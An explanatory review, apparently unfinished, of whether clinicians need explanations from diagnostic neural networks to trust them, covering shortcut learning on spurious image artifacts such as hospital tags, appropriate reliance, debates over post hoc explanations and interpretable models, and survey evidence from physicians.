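# Clinicians' trust in diagnostic neural networks and the detection of spurious image artifacts

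## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A diagnostic network is a deep neural network that takes a medical image and outputs a probability for one or more diagnoses. Developers have built them for many kinds of images, including chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions. In most clinical uses, the network assists a clinician, who makes the diagnosis.

A common claim is that clinicians will adopt a diagnostic neural network only if they can see why it reached a diagnosis and confirm that it did not rely on something irrelevant in the image, such as a hospital tag or a pen mark. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, called the lack of transparency "a significant impediment" to adoption in healthcare and other fields where errors are costly, and thought it crucial for practitioners to have some insight into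 the algorithm's decision about a patient. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, still holds that routine use depends on clinicians' trust, and that trust depends partly on transparency, but adds that explanations are not enough unless they improve clinical judgment.

### How developers train a diagnostic network

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The standard design for processing such grids is the convolutional neural network. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) describes it for radiologists. The first layer slides small grids of numbers, called kernels and typically 3 × 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies the kernel's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, with high values wherever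 the image contains a particular simple pattern, such as a vertical edge. The next layer does the same to the output of the first, so later layers respond to combinations of patterns. The last layers combine these responses into a probability.

Nobody picks the numbers in the kernels by hand. Developers collect images with known diagnoses, the labels, and run them through the network in small batches. A formula called the loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The training program then adjusts every parameter (every adjustable number in the network) by a small step that reduces the loss:

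w := w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here w is the parameter, L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, and α sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the outputs match the labels closely. Developers set aside some labelled images as a test set, which they ideally use only once, at the end.

Because this procedure makes no reference to anatomy or disease, any pattern in the pixels that brings the outputs closer to the labels will lower the loss, whether it is an enlarged heart or a letter in the corner of the film.

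No one can tell which pattern a network used by inspecting its parameters afterwards. Anyone with the file can print out all the millions of parameters, but a single one has no medical meaning because its effect depends on the others in its layer and on every layer that follows. Yamashita and colleagues write that a network leaves no "audit trail". By contrast, a doctor using a paper risk score can see that a certain age adds one point.

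That needs a small qualification as of late 2026, because researchers can now recover part of what a network computes. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the internal signals of a chest X-ray network as 12,288 separate features. They kept the 120 that best separated images with a collapsed lung from images without one, and had a language model score each for how spurious it seemed. This method depends on the autoencoder and the language model's interpretation, so it is not the same as reading the network's parameters.

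### Spurious artifacts and shortcuts

A spurious artifact is an image feature that correlates with a diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious artifact or another non-medical cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term and defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

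In their simplest example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures correctly as long as they kept this layout. Once the shapes could appear in the other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had been classifying by location rather than shape. They also cite a pneumonia network that detected a hospital-specific metal token on the X-ray.

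This is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) recount in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that the literature also uses "spurious correlation" and "confounder" for much the same thing.

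The usual examples of spurious cues are objects with a specific location in the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists surgical skin markings, chest drains and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. But when Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100 features of breast MRI scans and patients for *SpurBreast*, one of the two strongest spurious signals was the scanner's magnetic field strength, which affects the entire image. A clinician who wants to confirm that a network ignored a pen mark knows what to look for, but can't point to field strength in any one part of the image. Other cues are too subtle for people to see at all.

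### A hospital tag, worked through

Three measures of performance come up throughout the literature. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the network classifies as diseased. Specificity is the share of healthy images that it classifies as healthy. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the network gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate diseased from healthy images perfectly.

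Suppose a set of images from one hospital contains 500 diseased and 500 healthy cases. A text tag appears on 80% of the diseased images, perhaps because they come from a ward with its own portable scanner, and on none of the healthy ones. Suppose also that training has produced a network that uses only the tag, labeling images with it as diseased and images without it as healthy.

On a test set from the same source, this network flags the 400 diseased images with a tag, misses the 100 without one, and correctly clears all 500 healthy images. It is right on 900 of 1,000 images, although it contains no information about the disease. Two other hospitals then install it, one that tags every image and one that tags none.

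| Where the network runs (500 diseased, 500 healthy) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set from the original source | 80% | 100% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Hospital that tags every image | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Hospital that tags no image | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

At the hospital that tags everything, the network gives every healthy patient a false alarm. The failure is more dangerous at the hospital that tags nothing, because the network misses every case without any obvious sign of failure. If only 5% of that hospital's patients had the disease, the network would still be right 95% of the time.

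The original test set could not have revealed any of this, because it contained the same artifact in the same proportion as the training set. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) showed the effect with real X-rays in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They pasted a hospital tag onto 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the training images that showed an enlarged heart, left the healthy images untagged, and tested each network on images with the same proportion of tags. The AUC rose with the share of tagged images and came close to 1 when every diseased image had a tag.

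This set-up is common because researchers usually make test sets by splitting one collection of images at random. Pathak and colleagues point out that this preserves the same biases on both sides of the split. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of work published from 2010 to 2024, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

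Testing at a second hospital can reveal the fault only if that hospital uses tags differently. If it also tags its sickest patients, the score stays high. Even if the score drops, the tag may not be the cause, since a new scanner or a different mix of patients could also lower it. A developer who already suspects the tag can test for it without an explanation method, by erasing the tag from some images, adding it to others and watching the output. Explanations are appealing because they might draw attention to an artifact that nobody had thought to test for.

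### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Most of this research treats trust as an attitude, a clinician's willingness to depend on the network when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would matter. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the clinician's decisions follow the network's output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

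Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* discusses Hatherley's argument that only a party with commitments can betray anyone, so an algorithm can be reliable but never trustworthy. The empirical studies use "trust" in a thinner sense that doesn't require commitments, and little in their results depends on the dispute.

Appropriate reliance means following the network when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it oneself.

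*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses arithmetic to show why the amount of reliance is a poor guide to its quality. If a system is right in 7 out of 10 yes-or-no decisions, a person who always follows it is right 70% of the time. A person who follows it in exactly 7 cases may be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, depending on which 7. If they choose those 7 at random, their expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, which is lower than if they had always followed the system.

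So relying more on the system sometimes improves accuracy. When people cannot tell good advice from bad, their accuracy rises steadily the more they follow a system that is right more than half the time, but it never exceeds the system's own accuracy. To do better than the network alone, a clinician has to overrule it in the right cases, and a general increase in trust does not improve that ability.

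Suppose a radiologist at the hospital without tags would find 90 out of 100 diseased patients unaided. If the radiologist defers to the tag network on a random half of the images, the number falls to about 45. An explanation that made the radiologist trust the network more would lower the number further.

To measure appropriate reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have people decide, see the advice, and then decide again. They calculate how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first keep their answer despite wrong advice. If a radiologist switches in 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps the original answer in 4 of 10 of the second, the rates are 75% and 40%. An explanation that raised the first rate but lowered the second would have increased reliance without making it more appropriate. The rates exclude cases where the person's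 first decision matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

Few clinical studies check whether trust matches the system's actual correctness. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust. Of those, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour (some did both), and only 6 compared trust with correctness. They warn that higher reported trust is not evidence of well-judged reliance. Studies outside medicine often have better measures but less relevant participants. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, but 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

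*Between map and maze*, a review of how healthcare research uses the concept of trust, observes that the terms "overtrust" and "undertrust" imply a universal standard for how much trust a system should get. That is a fair criticism of trust questionnaires, but it applies less to appropriate reliance, which compares each decision with the correct diagnosis, provided that diagnosis is known.

### Four claims in one

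These terms divide the claim about explanations and adoption into four separate claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

1. Clinicians withhold trust from a network that gives no explanation. Surveys and interviews bear on this, but they record what clinicians say they would do. Experiments that show the same output with and without an explanation, and compare both trust and reliance, are stronger evidence.

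2. Explanations reveal spurious artifacts. This is a question about the methods, and clinicians' opinions cannot answer it. Audits of trained networks can show that an explanation once exposed a shortcut, but not how many it missed. For that, researchers have to plant an artifact themselves, confirm that the network relies on it, and see whether the explanation picks it up.

3. Clinicians who see the explanation act on it. The evidence has to come from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions. Some of the network's answers must be wrong, or wrong for a reason that the explanation makes visible. A study in which the network is nearly always right can show that clinicians follow it, but can hardly show that they know when to stop.

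4. Adoption depends on explanations. Here the record of what hospitals have bought and used, and what regulators have demanded, counts for more than stated intentions. The word "only" makes this part easy to refute: widespread use of networks without explanations would be enough, whatever clinicians say they require.

The worst case is that explanations increase clinicians' trust but don't reveal artifacts. The radiologist at the hospital without tags would then follow the network more readily because its explanations looked reassuring, and would miss more patients who have the disease.

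## Arguments for and against requiring an explanation

In research on image-classifying networks, the claim that clinicians need explanations first appeared as a reason for building explanation methods. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) wrote that a physician using a deep neural network to diagnose a patient "will most likely not trust an automated diagnosis" without understanding the reason for it. As an example of such a reason, they described a brain image highlighting the regions that differ from those of healthy people, which the physician could use to check the diagnosis.

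This was a prediction about how physicians behave, but the paper's experiments used only everyday photographs and involved no physicians. The 2017 version, which called such insight crucial for practitioners, added a medical demonstration. Zintgraf and colleagues took MRI brain scans from 100 patients with HIV and 70 healthy people and trained a classifier on 70 from each group. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, and is far simpler than a deep network. It was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers overlaid the scans with red for evidence of HIV and blue for evidence against it, but claimed "no medical validity" for the results. They left assessment by experts outside the paper's scope, so the prediction about physicians remained untested in both versions.

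They also assumed that the better a classifier is, the closer its explanations come to the true difference between the groups. This assumption fails when a classifier relies on a shortcut. The tag network in the earlier example was right on 90% of its test images, but a faithful explanation of it would have pointed to the tag.

Around 2016, researchers commonly took the need for explanations for granted. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) complained that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically".

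### What an explanation is supposed to achieve

Philosophers have since tried to supply an argument for requiring explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) discusses three problems identified by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. The justification problem is that a clinician who cannot follow the network's reasoning is not justified in accepting its conclusion. The antidiscrimination problem is that the clinician cannot tell whether the output has been compromised by bias or by spurious reasoning, such as reliance on hospital tags or pen marks. The reconciliation problem is that the clinician has no rational way to resolve a disagreement with the network.

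Krishnan does not think these problems make explanations a requirement. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that interpretability is usually a means to an end that users may be able to reach in other ways. In a summary of the paper, Pedeferri (2021) writes that people might want to understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. A complete account of the inner workings would not supply the reasons, just as a description of how someone's neurons fired would not give their reasons for an answer. Krishnan does not go as far as saying that the concept should be abandoned.

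Her approach works better for justifying trust in a network than for detecting spurious reasoning. A clinician who knows that a network has been right on 95% of similar images has a justification for accepting its output, even without knowing how it works. But the erasing test works only for an artifact that someone already suspects.

Disagreements between a radiologist and a network are harder still to settle. Suppose the radiologist is right on 85% of images and the network on 90%, the answer is always yes or no, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 images they will disagree on 220, with the network right on 135 of those and the radiologist on 85. Based on their track records, the radiologist should follow the network every time, which yields 90% accuracy. If the radiologist could identify the 85 exceptions, accuracy would rise to 98.5%. Supporters of explanations hope to capture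 some of that gain, which track records alone can't provide because they are the same for every image.

### The case against post hoc explanations

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that approximates the network's reasoning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it reproduced the network's calculation completely, it would equal the network, and nobody would need the network itself. An explanation that agrees with the network in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no firm basis for trusting the explanation or the network.

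A model built to explain another may rely on different features, even where their outputs agree. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can match the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never uses race.

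The same thing could happen with the tag network. Someone might explain it with a second model that happens to detect the disease perfectly. The second model flags all 500 diseased images, the tag network flags 400 of them, and both clear all 500 healthy ones, so they agree on 900 of the 1,000 images. By that measure the second model is a 90% accurate explanation, and it would lead a clinician to believe that the network responds to signs of disease.

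Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong, because a description can leave out most of what a network does and still be true. For example, "Erasing this tag lowers the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.1" can be a true statement about a network with millions of parameters. The method in the Zintgraf papers, which replaces patches of an image and records how the prediction changes, produces statements of roughly this kind. Rudin's argument does show, however, that a clinician has no guarantee that the omitted part is unimportant.

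Heat maps often leave out what the clinician wants to know. Rudin points out that they show which part of an image a network uses, but not how the network uses it. In one example, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog looked essentially the same. Heat maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the diagnosis or label. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this from readers.

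Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), conclude that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. A bright patch over the lower left lung on a heat map could mean that the network found pneumonia, or that it responded to the outline of the heart or to a texture produced by the scanner. The heat map is the same in each case, so the clinician has to guess, and the natural guess is pneumonia.

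How well a heat map reveals a spurious artifact depends on the artifact. A tag in the corner of an X-ray has no medical meaning, so a highlight there is enough to reveal the problem. A chest drain is harder to detect this way because it lies over the chest, where a radiologist expects to see highlights anyway. A heat map can't show magnetic field strength, because it has no location in the image.

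In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) focus more on how explanations affect users, who they say gain "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the network works. They add that explanations can be unstable, since changing a few pixels may produce a quite different one, and that people tend to fit explanations into a story they already believe. They make an exception for researchers, who may find it useful to generate many approximations of a network and test the hypotheses these suggest. That exception covers developers looking for artifacts, who can follow up a suspicious heat map by editing the image and running the network again, whereas clinicians usually have only the picture.

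Babic and Cohen (2024) turned these objections into a test for lawmakers. They argue that explanations should be morally or legally required only if they can guide action, reveal the actual reasons for a decision and support judgments such as blame. Current methods often fail on all of these. Heat maps from the tag network, for example, could fail to guide action. A hospital that saw the lungs highlighted might expect the network to work anywhere with similar patients, and would learn otherwise only after the network had missed cases.

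### Interpretable models as a replacement

Rudin proposes that developers stop explaining black boxes and build inherently interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful because they are the calculation itself. Critics usually object that such models are less accurate, which Rudin calls a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past diagnoses. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the problems they found in the data. A developer could catch a spurious artifact in the same way.

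Images are a harder case because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that requiring interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning altogether. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu take a milder position in *Justifiability and AI* (2026). They favour interpretable models where developers can build them, but say that such models are difficult to scale to text and images and may not always exist.

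This disagreement is partly about what counts as an interpretable model. Babic and his co-authors mostly have linear models and decision trees in mind. Rudin also includes models that are only partly constrained and models that base predictions on similar cases, which suit images better. Developers have to measure whether those models perform as well as an ordinary network on a given diagnostic task.

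Whether to require an explanation also depends on the model's purpose. Babic and colleagues would accept a less accurate but interpretable model for deciding which patients get scarce dialysis machines, because the people affected are owed a fair and open procedure. They put accuracy first for detecting an abnormal heart rhythm.

### The case that proven reliability is enough

If explanations are this doubtful, hospitals could do without them and instead ask for proof that the network works. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and that they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century though why it works is still uncertain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, who cite London, add paracetamol as another example.

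The history of medicine also includes bad treatments with plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because participants taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths. On this view, a plausible heat map is no better evidence than a plausible theory of disease, and rejecting the more accurate of two networks because it lacks an explanation will harm patients.

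Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue that trust in a drug rests mostly on the institutions around it, such as clinical trials, regulators and hospitals. They conclude that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and there are acceptable ethical reasons for how its use distributes benefits and harms. They also argue that understanding is not sufficient for trust. Suppose a simple and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donor organs slightly lowers a patient's chances for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood the algorithm would trust it less. This is a fair point against the idea that transparency builds trust, but it is also a good argument for transparency, since a clinician who learned about the hospital tag would rightly lose trust in the network.

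Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, gave the argument a general form, which they call computational reliabilism. A clinician is justified in believing an algorithm's output if there is good evidence that the algorithm is reliable, such as validation results or a record of successful use. They conclude that opacity is less of a problem for knowledge than many scholars think, but accept that justified belief doesn't by itself justify action. A dermatologist may have good grounds for believing that a lesion is malignant and still have to consider the risks of surgery and what the patient wants.

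In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear, focusing on that gap between justified belief and justified action. Replying to this and other commentaries, Durán and Jongsma wrote that one of the most prominent worries they shared was about the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

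### How far the comparison with medicines holds

A drug that works in a trial may fail in a new population. Doctors often treat patients who are older than the trial participants or have other illnesses, and have to judge whether the result still applies. So the comparison between networks and drugs is not undermined just because a network can fail at a new hospital.

A drug and the tag network fail for different reasons, though. A drug acts through human biology, most of which trial participants share with patients in the clinic. The tag network depends on one hospital's habit of tagging its sickest patients. Other hospitals have no reason to share it, and the original hospital could end it by buying a new scanner.

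Even a randomized trial could miss the fault. If the original hospital randomly assigned patients to diagnosis with or without the network, tags would still appear on 80% of the diseased images, and the network would look useful. Adding hospitals helps only if researchers report the results for each one. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size and case mix take part, nine of them tag their images as the original hospital does, and one uses no tags. The network would detect 80% of the disease at the nine hospitals and none at the tenth. The pooled sensitivity would be 72% and the specificity 100%, which some readers might find acceptable.

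London's own conditions partly address this objection. Developers would have to state the exact task, test the network on data from varied settings, compare it with standard care in prospective trials and keep auditing it after release. A network that met these conditions would deserve considerable trust. In 2021, however, Babic and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI-based devices through a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The argument from medicines therefore offers little support for a device that has not been through the equivalent of a drug trial.

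A test of accuracy can also miss a dangerous prediction. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The neural network was the most accurate, but it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for the general population. Hospitals had been sending those patients directly to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The prediction was correct for patients who received this usual care, but using it to decide who needed care would have been dangerous. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma.

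London replies that the team should have defined the intended use and validated the network for that use. Validation would have revealed the problem if someone had thought to check the asthma patients separately. With a readable model, nobody needs to think of asthma in advance, because its weight in the model is visible. A diagnostic network has no such readable list of weights, so a faithful explanation would help in the same way, by suggesting which hospitals and patients to test next.

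Grote takes a similar view in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), arguing that opacity is a problem to the extent that it prevents a model from working in new settings or leads to worse joint decisions by clinicians and machines.

### The 2026 defence of post hoc explanations

Hatherley and colleagues agree with the critics that post hoc explanations don't replicate a network's reasoning, but deny that this makes the explanations useless. Human experts often give reasons that don't match the process that produced their judgment, and their colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. Similarly, scientists learn from idealized models that are, strictly speaking, false.

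They argue that users can still gain functional understanding, which includes the ability to predict how the output will change when the input changes. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved this ability, and one by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists working with a network more accurate. Finally, they say that explanations can help clinicians justify decisions if hospitals combine the explanations with information about the system's designers, training data, reliability and known failures. Reliabilists ask for most of that information, so it is unclear how much the explanation itself adds to the justification.

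Defenders of post hoc explanations concede that these may not reliably detect when a network depends on spurious correlations, but respond that they can still help users distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. Even if so, this does not make up for the failure to detect spurious correlations. A network that relies on a hospital tag will give mostly correct answers as long as the tag appears with the disease, so a radiologist who is good at spotting wrong answers will find few to object to. The defence therefore supports giving clinicians explanations for several purposes, but offers little support for using them to rule out reliance on a hospital tag or a pen mark.

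Hatherley and colleagues also accept that explanations can be biased and can make users overconfident, but they reply that human explanations have the same faults and see no reason to hold machines to a higher standard. One reason for a higher standard is that a network's shortcut affects every hospital that installs it, so it can reach more patients than one radiologist's bad habit. Another is that a human colleague can answer a follow-up question.

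Their practical suggestions do not depend on this comparison. Developers could make clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the output, make them wait thirty seconds for it, or show them several explanations instead of one. Hospitals could introduce systems cautiously and reversibly, and monitor them afterwards. They consider post hoc explanations useful but "not a silver-bullet solution".

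### Which of these disputes are empirical

Some of the disagreement is about values, which experiments cannot settle. People disagree about whether a patient is owed reasons as well as a correct diagnosis, and about how much accuracy to give up for a fair procedure when medical equipment or donor organs are scarce.

Most of the remaining arguments are predictions. Rudin expects interpretable image models to perform as well as black boxes, which developers can check by building both and testing them on the same images. Babic and colleagues expect explanations to create false confidence, while Hatherley and colleagues expect them to help clinicians overrule wrong outputs. Either prediction could be right under some conditions. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review, notes that explanations may increase, decrease or not affect clinicians' trust, depending on how they are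 presented and interpreted.

Whether explanations expose spurious artifacts is also an empirical question. The critics doubt that they do, partly because of experiments by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, and a plausible heat map does not resolve those doubts. The original prediction, that physicians will not trust a diagnosis without a reason, is the easiest to begin testing because researchers can ask physicians.

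## What clinicians say they need: surveys and interviews

When asked, most physicians say they want explanations from AI. Diprose and colleagues found that 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI to AI without explanations. But they did not ask anyone to trade explainability against accuracy, as *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* points out. A physician who gives up nothing to get an explanation has little reason to decline it, so we learn more from studies that make clinicians rank explanations against other things or choose between them.

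### Explanation against accuracy, liability and time

Gotta, Grünewald and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of AI in radiology*, surveyed 169 German internists, surgeons and general practitioners who refer patients for imaging. Asked what would influence their trust in AI, 56.3% chose transparency, 25.0% clear rules on liability and 11.7% data protection. The transparency answer combined explaining how a system works with disclosing its training data, so it doesn't measure support for explanations alone. Accuracy was not among the reported answers, so the result shows that transparency matters more to these physicians than liability, but not whether it matters more than accuracy.

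*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) reports on 122 completed surveys from members and trainees of Australia's national dermatology college. When asked what they would need to know to trust AI, 91% rated accuracy and performance as essential or highly important, 90.2% said the same of limitations, and 82% of information on datasets and populations. In a separate question about risks, 56.5% were strongly concerned about not understanding how the AI arrived at its output, close to the 59.3% who worried about inaccurate screening or diagnosis. Respondents could rate everything highly, so these figures do not show what they would give up if they had to choose.

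In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 2,708 Chinese physicians to rank five attributes from 1 (most important) to 5. The survey concerned AI that prescribes drugs, not AI that reads images. Expediency, which mainly meant fitting the workflow and saving time, had an average rank of 1.9, and proven efficacy had 2.0. Explainability ranked much lower at 3.5, followed by governance (3.7) and transparency about how developers built the model (3.8).

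For images, the most direct evidence comes from a German-language choice experiment on skin cancer diagnosis with 115 dermatologists and 178 patients. Participants chose repeatedly between hypothetical AI systems that differed in several features at once. From such choices, researchers estimate how much each option adds to a system's appeal, its utility u. The importance of a feature is the gap between its best and worst options, as a share of the gaps for all features:

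importance of feature k = (max u_k − min u_k) / Σ_j (max u_j − min u_j)

For dermatologists, accuracy had an average importance of 33% and explainability 20%. Importance here is the share of a system's total possible gain in appeal, across five features, that comes from improving one feature from its worst level to its best. A dermatologist with these values would choose the most accurate system without an explanation over the least accurate one with a full explanation, other things being equal. Patients gave more weight to explainability (27%) than to accuracy (21%).

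These percentages depend on the options offered. Accuracy ranged widely, from worse to better than the average dermatologist, and participants never had to decide whether an explanation was worth two percentage points of accuracy. The experiment also treated "traceability" (who can follow the AI's assessment) as a separate feature, so 20% probably understates the total weight participants gave to transparency.

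The same experiment comes closer than any of the surveys to testing whether clinicians make explanations a condition of adoption. On paper, about 36% of the dermatologists (95% confidence interval 27% to 45%) consistently ruled out systems that did not explain individual cases. The others were willing to weigh explanations against other features.

Von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, had German radiologists choose between tools that differed in provider, application, effect on quality, time savings and price. The choice experiment left out explanations, so it cannot show how much radiologists value them.

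Interviews with radiologists who have used AI are consistent with the rankings. For *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich. All 18 said that speed and time savings would affect whether they used a tool, and 17 named accuracy or reliability as a reason for trust. Sixteen cared which institution was behind the tool, and nine mentioned transparency. Two said that even a very accurate program would not be worth using if it slowed them down much, and one of them put the limit at ten minutes per scan.

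In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study about electrocardiograms, most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision as long as it was highly accurate. Some pointed out that the software they already used gave no reasons and their own readings relied partly on instinct. Pathologists may be harder to satisfy. *A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system* argues that they need more interpretability, as well as more accuracy and better workflow integration, because their diagnosis is the reference standard for many cancers.

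### Three wishes behind the word "transparency"

A clinician who asks for transparency may want to know why this patient got this result, when the tool fails, or whether developers tested it on patients like the clinician's own. Surveys often combine these questions. For the radiologists in Chupetlovska's study, transparency covered who built a program, how they built it, how it reached its conclusions, and what might make it malfunction. In some studies, the questions can still be roughly separated.

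| Study | Why this patient got this result | When the tool fails | Whether it suits one's own patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partridge and colleagues, 122 dermatologists and trainees | 56.5% strongly concerned about not understanding how AI reached its output | 90.2% need to know its limitations | 82% need information on datasets and populations |
| Chupetlovska and colleagues, 18 radiologists | 50% want transparency, including how the program reaches conclusions | Included in the same 50% | 50% want to know the patient population in the training data |
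| Zhang and colleagues, 2,708 physicians, on drug prescribing | 47.0% want the model's reasoning when it disagrees with them | 54.2% want monitoring of quality, bias and safety | 48.2% want development data from patients similar to theirs |

The percentages are not comparable because the questions differed too much. But the table shows that many clinicians want information about the tool as a whole, which a heat map for one patient cannot supply.

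Clinicians most want to know why a patient got a result when they disagree with it. In the survey for *CheXplain* (2020), a prototype that helps physicians understand a chest X-ray network, US referring physicians said they would be more likely to need an explanation when they thought the AI was wrong or were unsure whether its result or their own judgment was right. Interviewees in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* also wanted the AI's reasoning mainly when its result differed from their own assessment.

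Opening the explanation only when the network disagrees is a sensible way to save time, but it limits how often a clinician would catch a shortcut. Suppose a radiologist at the tag network's original hospital finds 90% of the disease unaided and clears every healthy image. The two agree on about 360 of the 400 tagged images, so the radiologist has no reason to check the explanation. On the other 40, the radiologist has missed the disease, opens the explanation and could see the tag highlighted. The radiologist would then probably dismiss the network's finding, even though the disease is present.

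They also disagree on about 90 of the 100 diseased images without a tag, which the network classifies as healthy. The explanation may be no help for these images, because erasing patches from an image without a tag would not change the output, and a heat map made that way would be blank. The explanations for cases where everyone agreed would be more useful for finding the shortcut.

The radiologists in Chupetlovska's study compared knowing when a tool fails to their understanding of MRI physics. They don't know every detail of the scanner, but they know enough to recognize a fault and have some idea of its cause. A developer could provide much of this knowledge by listing the scanners, patient groups and image types on which the network did badly. For the tag network, the line "misses disease on images without a tag" would be enough, but the developer would have to discover the fault first.

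Radiologists also learn about a tool's failures by using it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 US radiologists who had used a tool for detecting bleeding inside the skull. A third said the time they spent checking false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, and only about one in ten reported faster reading. Respondents were much more willing to trust the tool when it agreed with them. Trust of that kind offers little protection against mistakes they share with the tool, and it makes the tool less useful for catching what they missed.

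### Evidence from similar patients

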